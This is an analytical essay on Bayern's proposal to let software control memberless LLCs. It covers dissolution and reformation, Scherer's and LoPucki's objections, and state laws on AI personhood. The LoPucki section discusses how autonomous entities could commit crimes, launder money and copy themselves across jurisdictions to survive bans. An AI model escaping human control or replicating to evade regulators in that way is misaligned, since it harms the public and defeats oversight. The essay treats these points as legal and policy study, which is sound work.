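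Slow drift is harder to correct than hacking. Bayern admits that the doctrine "may not apply directly" where a company has no identifiable owners, and hopes it will inspire judges to adapt. In the charity example, there are no owners whose expectations have changed. A judge could look to the expectations of the dead founder, the researchers who apply for grants or the public, but these might conflict, and Bayern gives no rule for choosing among them.

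#### Dissolution by a court

Under RULLCA, a member can also ask a court to dissolve the company when it is "not reasonably practicable" to run it according to the operating agreement, or when those in control have acted fraudulently, illegally or oppressively. Bayern suggests that courts might use this power when changed circumstances have made an algorithm's control unproductive or meaningless.

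A zero-member LLC has no member to ask a court to dissolve it. Even if someone else could ask, the charity would probably survive, because it can still carry out its operating agreement even though it achieves nothing useful. Deadlock, another common ground for dissolution, is also unlikely when a single program makes every decision.

Bayern's earlier work adds to the doubt. In his 2019 essay, he stressed that courts very rarely dissolve a company for deadlock, and that founders could use private contracts to make suits seeking dissolution less likely. Those points helped to show that autonomous entities would survive. By 2021, he was presenting the courts' power to dissolve deadlocked companies as a promising way to restrain these entities.

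The state can dissolve an LLC without waiting for a member to act, usually because the company has not paid its fees or has no agent to receive lawsuits. Bayern mentions this as another possible form of oversight, though states do not use it widely. If a program paid the fees on time and kept an agent, the state would have neither of these reasons to act, even if the program's work had become pointless.

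#### Correcting the document

In the book, Bayern also discusses reformation, in which a court corrects a document that does not match what the parties agreed. If the founder meant to cap each grant at $50,000 but the operating agreement sets the cap at $500,000, a court could correct the figure. It could also correct a coding error if the agreement stated the founder's purpose in words as well as adopting the program, which gives founders a good reason to write the purpose down.

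Courts normally use reformation to correct mistakes that existed when the parties signed a document. The charity's agreement recorded the founder's wishes accurately, but circumstances changed later, so courts could help only by extending the doctrine from correcting a text to updating it. Also, a party to the document normally requests reformation, and here the only party may be dead.

#### Finding someone to bring the case

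Bayern suggested that organizations might have to nominate responsible individuals when they register, so that no one could use registration to hide assets or wrongdoing. He also thought registration would be a convenient point to require insurance. Although Bayern had a different purpose, a statute could build on his suggestion by giving the nominated person the right to ask a court for dissolution or reformation, with a duty to name a successor.

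Charity law offers another model. State attorneys general can sue to enforce charitable trusts, and courts can redirect a trust's money to a similar purpose when the original one becomes impossible or impracticable. If a legislature extended both powers to memberless companies, a court could move the philanthropist's money to research on another disease without closing the charity. The model would be less suitable for an ordinary business, such as a vending-machine network, which may have no public purpose for an attorney general to protect.

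## Why Bayern would answer harmful conduct and not forbid the form

Bayern opposes banning ownerless companies, even though a ban would spare lawmakers the trouble of correcting them. Bayern argues this most directly in the 2019 essay *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* Bayern wrote it with courts in mind and mostly set policy aside, but had to answer Scherer's argument that courts would reject memberless companies as absurd. Bayern replies that a court would need "a substantive reason" to reject them.

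Bayern (2014) called memberless entities "a useful legal structure" for autonomous systems. He defends them more fully in his 2021 book, where he also accepts that their widespread use would put pressure on the law.

### A house that software bought

In Bayern's example, an intelligent robot controls an LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company that owns it. The neighbours, or perhaps the former owner, sue on the grounds that the company could not lawfully continue after its last member left.

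The purchase does not seem to have wronged anyone. The seller received the agreed price. The neighbours have no general right to choose who owns the house next door, and if the robot made too much noise, they could sue the company for nuisance like any other owner. Bayern asks what claim they would bring and under which part of the statute. He doubts that anyone can answer until such companies are in use.

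The possible remedies are also odd. If the court reversed the sale, the seller would return $350,000 and get back a house worth $390,000, gaining $40,000 from a deal that had done the seller no harm. If the seller also kept the price, the gain would be $390,000. Dissolution would leave the sale in place and only begin a winding up, which can take years and during which the company can still sell property and defend lawsuits. Anything left after the company paid its debts would normally go to its members, but it has none. The neighbours would get a new neighbour but no compensation.

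The example is a good argument against undoing past dealings, especially since an online business might have completed millions of transactions before anyone challenged it. It is a weaker argument against ordering the company to close while letting the purchase stand. Bayern also chose a case in which nobody is harmed. His question about who could sue is easier to answer if the state brings the case, because he accepts that a state can regulate or dissolve such a company like any other.

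Bayern grants that some autonomous entities might do harm, for instance through dead-hand control, and he would have the law respond to any such abuse. He compares them with ordinary LLCs, which buyers have used to hide who owns expensive property. Newspapers had documented this for years, yet, he writes, "nobody thinks to call the LLC statutes themselves absurd".

The comparison is convincing for a careless drone operator or a dishonest van seller, because tort and contract law can deal with the conduct no matter who runs the company. It is less convincing for secrecy, which comes from the legal form itself. Congress eventually responded to secret ownership with a rule about companies in general, not only penalties for people who misused them.

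### Scherer's objections

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Scherer relies heavily on definitions to argue that a memberless LLC is no longer an LLC. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Bayern answers that this definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires" and cannot override the state's 180-day rule. If the definition permits 180 days without members, a court cannot use it to decide how many days would be too many.

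Scherer also argues that RULLCA requires either members or managers to run the company. But the act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so every LLC belongs to one class or the other, whether or not it has any members. Scherer takes the New York statute's use of "him or her" for managers as a sign that the legislature expected humans to be in control. Bayern points out that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

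Bayern has the better of these exchanges. He also shows that the law already allows some companies without members. Virginia lets an LLC begin with no members and sets no default time limit for replacing the last member to leave. RULLCA allows "shelf" companies, which a founder registers without members and keeps until someone needs them. Bayern admits that shelf companies differ from a company that is actively doing business. They are also weak support for a company that will never have another member, because they are only waiting for their first.

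Scherer's broader objection is that courts do not follow a statute's literal words to an absurd result. Bayern says he would gladly avoid a literal reading even if its results were merely bad, but he thinks Scherer has identified only an unfamiliar result. Single-owner companies, now common, once seemed strange to lawyers too.

Bayern adds that legal personhood for software is hardly absurd, since scholars have debated it for decades and the European Parliament has proposed a status of "electronic persons". This reply is weaker because the Parliament was asking for new legislation, whereas Scherer doubts that American legislatures have already allowed something similar without noticing. A judge who thinks such a large change requires a deliberate decision could accept everything Bayern says about the wording and still rule against him.

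### Where a ban would draw the line

If a legislature prohibited memberless LLCs, founders could get nearly the same result by keeping members who have no practical power. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, a summary for an Oxford law blog, Bayern asks whether a zero-member LLC really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. A ban that also covered LLCs with powerless members might catch ordinary businesses, because many require a large majority for important changes.

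Bayern's essay nevertheless suggests where the law could draw a line. He writes that a founder who remains the only member gives the software no meaningful new freedom, because the founder could rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the profits. On that reasoning, the test is whether a living person can change the company's course, and a statute could require every LLC to have such a person. Some cases would be clear and others difficult, as they are when judges decide who controls a company for other legal purposes.

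Enforcement is a bigger problem. Operating agreements are private, so an official who looked up a memberless company would probably see nothing unusual. Someone would have to suspect the arrangement and prove it in court, and a dishonest founder could misrepresent it. Bayern concludes that the law probably could not prevent these structures even if people wanted it to.

The claim that prohibition is impossible is too strong, because people evade many laws that are still worth having. The philanthropist and the publisher in Bayern's book would probably obey a ban. The people most likely to ignore it are those who wanted the company for something harmful, so a ban might stop useful companies more reliably than dangerous ones. This seems a better argument against prohibition than impossibility.

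A state with a ban would also have to deal with companies from states without one. Under the internal-affairs doctrine, it would normally have to accept how those companies govern themselves, but not what they do to outsiders. The state could still require insurance or a human supervisor for any drone that flies there, wherever the company that owns it was formed. Congress could set a national rule, and Bayern limits his point about other states to current law.

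### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts much of Bayern's account of the law but draws the opposite conclusion. He questions the memberless version but thinks that the cross-ownership variant probably works in nearly every state and that software can control most other types of company. To test this, he formed a Delaware corporation with no board of directors and an LLC as its manager, and the state granted the charter.

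LoPucki also agrees that a ban would be hard to enforce. States compete to sell company charters, which supplied 27 percent of Delaware's budget in 2004, and a company can move to a friendlier jurisdiction without moving its operations. Bayern treats such facts as reasons not to attempt a ban, but LoPucki sees them as reasons to end the competition.

Bayern expects autonomous entities to have their greatest advantage in crime. A program that extorts money can already collect it in digital currency, but it cannot easily lease a building, open a bank account or sue a supplier. It could pretend to be human, though someone might discover the fraud at any time. For as little as $70, a company would give it a lawful identity and a way to move criminal money into the ordinary economy.

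Bayern had already answered part of this in the article first published in 2015. He saw "few systematic downsides" to memberless entities, because software can already do most of the same things with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki replies that the collaborator is a safeguard, because a human may refuse to go along with violence and the police can threaten an accomplice with prison. Software need not have scruples and cannot be imprisoned.

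Software is also easy to copy. LoPucki imagines an entity that has put a copy of itself in each of ten jurisdictions, all with a 90 percent chance of banning such entities. On average, one copy would survive. If the jurisdictions decided independently, the chance that at least one copy survived would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. It would be lower if legislatures tended to follow one another.

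The argument is weakest for ordinary crime committed for money. A fraudster who gives up control of a company can no longer be sure of receiving its profits, and can already hide behind a conventional shell company. LoPucki notes that the fraudster could program the company to send money back, but those payments might lead investigators to the fraudster.

The argument is stronger for terrorism, where the founder wants destruction rather than income, and for founders who want to avoid blame. LoPucki describes a founder who tells the software only to maximize its financial return and then gives up control. If the software later commits crimes, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended them. Bayern's proposal to give less weight to intent might help the victims sue, but it would not help prosecutors because it concerns private law.

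#### The remark about buying houses

In the 2021 book, Bayern blames science fiction for people's instinctive fear of such ideas. If malicious AI takes over the world, he writes, "it's unlikely to do it by buying houses". He adds that he can think of worse things than automating away landlords.

LoPucki is worried about a company's general ability to hold wealth, hire people and deal with strangers, which the joke doesn't address. The legal capacity that lets a company buy a house also lets it lease a laboratory or a data centre.

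The joke is also less reassuring now than it was in 2021. In 2018 LoPucki thought that a computer able to run a complex business might cost $500,000 to $1 million, and in 2019 Bayern called the house-buying robot fanciful given the technology of the time. By 2026, anyone can rent an AI agent that writes software, corresponds with suppliers and places orders with little supervision. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that systems able to copy themselves, govern themselves and do business independently complicate established property law.

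Lawyers have begun to design companies around such systems. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a project that uses Wyoming's statute to design an LLC in which an AI system carries out decisions, but only after a majority of the members approve each action. LoPucki's scenario has no such approval step, and a lack of capable software is no longer much of an obstacle to it.

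Bayern's point about collaborators is a better answer than the joke. A capable and malicious system would not need the zero-member LLC, since it could use an accomplice, use a conventional company or simply pose as a person. Bayern notes in the book that nobody in the United States checks birth certificates when recording a deed to land. Forbidding one legal form would therefore remove only a small part of the danger, and people harmed by a registered company can at least sue it.

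But this shows only that a ban would not be enough, not that the law can safely wait for harm and then respond. A court can award a pedestrian compensation after an accident, but a program that has spread across many companies might do damage that no court could repair.

A rule about conduct can apply before anyone is hurt; for example, the law requires pilots and banks to have licences. Similar limits on what powerful AI systems may do, whoever owns them, would fit Bayern's preference for regulating conduct and address LoPucki's worst cases more directly than a rule about LLC membership. They would need public regulation as well as private law.

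#### Disclosing who is in control

LoPucki's argument depends partly on states not knowing who controls the companies they register, which leaves them unable to tell which ones have no human controller. When he wrote, a bill to require disclosure had been before Congress for nine years, and he thought it had little chance of passing.

Congress did pass the bill, as the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, and the reporting rules took effect in 2024. They required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department which individuals owned or controlled them. In March 2025, however, the department issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States and kept the duty only for foreign companies registered to do business there. The exemption covers a zero-member LLC formed under American law, so its founder has nothing to report. LoPucki was wrong about the bill's passage,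 but the exemption supports his view that governments are reluctant to make companies reveal who controls them.

Disclosure would be awkward for an autonomous entity even without the exemption. A 2023 article in the New York Law Journal described a tension between the anonymity of DAOs, to which Utah had just given a legal form, and the federal requirement that companies name the people behind them. A zero-member LLC's truthful answer might be that nobody owns or controls it. Officials could still use that answer to decide which companies to watch. Such a disclosure rule would suit Bayern's approach fairly well, since it would apply to all companies and forbid none.

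### What state legislatures have done

Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states have changed their business law to accommodate companies that operate entirely through computer code. Vermont's statute lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology. Wyoming followed with a supplement to its LLC act for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). While that bill was pending, metalex and Abualy objected in *Wyoming's Legal DAO-saster* that it rested on a misunderstanding of how company law and contract law relate to the technology.

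These statutes are good evidence that states will accept code as a way of governing a company, but weaker evidence that they will accept companies with no people in them, because a DAO normally has token holders who vote.

Other legislation appears more hostile. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces the history of a 2022 Idaho statute under which artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood". The statute's sponsor warned colleagues about an orangutan with legal rights and a brothel staffed by robots, but admitted that nobody was seeking anything similar in Idaho. The first draft also denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which might have included human beings and corporations. The sponsor then narrowed "animals" to nonhuman animals and added an exception for business entities that Idaho law recognized before July 2022.

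The Idaho statute probably does not affect Bayern's technique, because denying personhood to a robot does not deny it to a company. Bayern agrees that a robot cannot hold title to a house, and relies on the LLC as the legal person. The statute's exception creates some doubt, because it could protect LLCs as a type of entity or only the companies that existed in 2022. The first reading is more plausible, since the second would leave every newer company in Idaho without the exception's protection. Still, not everyone thinks AI personhood and corporate personhood are easy to separate. Liebman notes that Linda Halsey has urged Idaho to repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the status of autonomous corporations.

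A year after recognizing DAOs, Utah prohibited governmental entities from granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence or recognizing such personhood. The word "recognize" might give a judge who disliked a memberless LLC an argument for treating the LLC as merely the software that controls it.

Tennessee joined these states in April 2026, when the governor signed SB 837, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). The law firm Orrick's tracker also lists it among the state's AI laws. The law generally excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the word "person" in Tennessee's code, according to the summary in LegiList's *SB 837* (2026). That could stop a program from becoming a member of an LLC, but Bayern's technique doesn't make the program a member.

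Counts of such laws can mislead. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists North Dakota among the states that have enacted one, but Liebman found that legislators there removed the prohibition and passed only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill seems to have stalled, since in June HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation. The White House intervened against a similar bill in Missouri, according to The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*.

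The Institute for Family Studies (2026) warns that AI personhood could insulate technology companies from liability for harm their systems cause. Bayern's position addresses this concern only for negligent designers, whom an LLC does not protect from liability.

A pending bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, comes much closer to forbidding what Bayern describes. It would void the appointment of an AI system as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity. The phrase "similar role" seems broad enough to defeat the argument that an operating agreement can adopt a program's decisions without appointing the program to anything. It is less clear whether Ohio could apply the rule to an LLC formed in New York, since the choice of managers is normally an internal affair.

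The bill would also bar AI from owning or controlling property, and would attribute assets associated with an AI system to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. In the house example, that could give a $390,000 house to a designer who left years earlier. But the bill's definition of a person includes companies, so the responsible person might instead be the LLC that operates the software, which would then keep the house.

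Other parts of the Ohio bill resemble Bayern's approach. Owners would have to supervise systems that could foreseeably hurt people, and a victim could ask a court to pierce the corporate veil if someone had deliberately underfunded a company to avoid paying damages. A legislature could adopt those provisions without the ban on AI managers. As of June 2026, the bill was still pending in a House committee (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*).

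Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, proposes a compromise that would allow AI to manage private firms other than corporations. Corporations would still need human managers because their decisions can do more harm to society. This would allow Bayern's LLCs, although an LLC can also grow large enough to do serious harm. Rhee thinks current law already requires human managers for corporations, but the charter LoPucki obtained from Delaware suggests the requirement may be easier to avoid than it looks.
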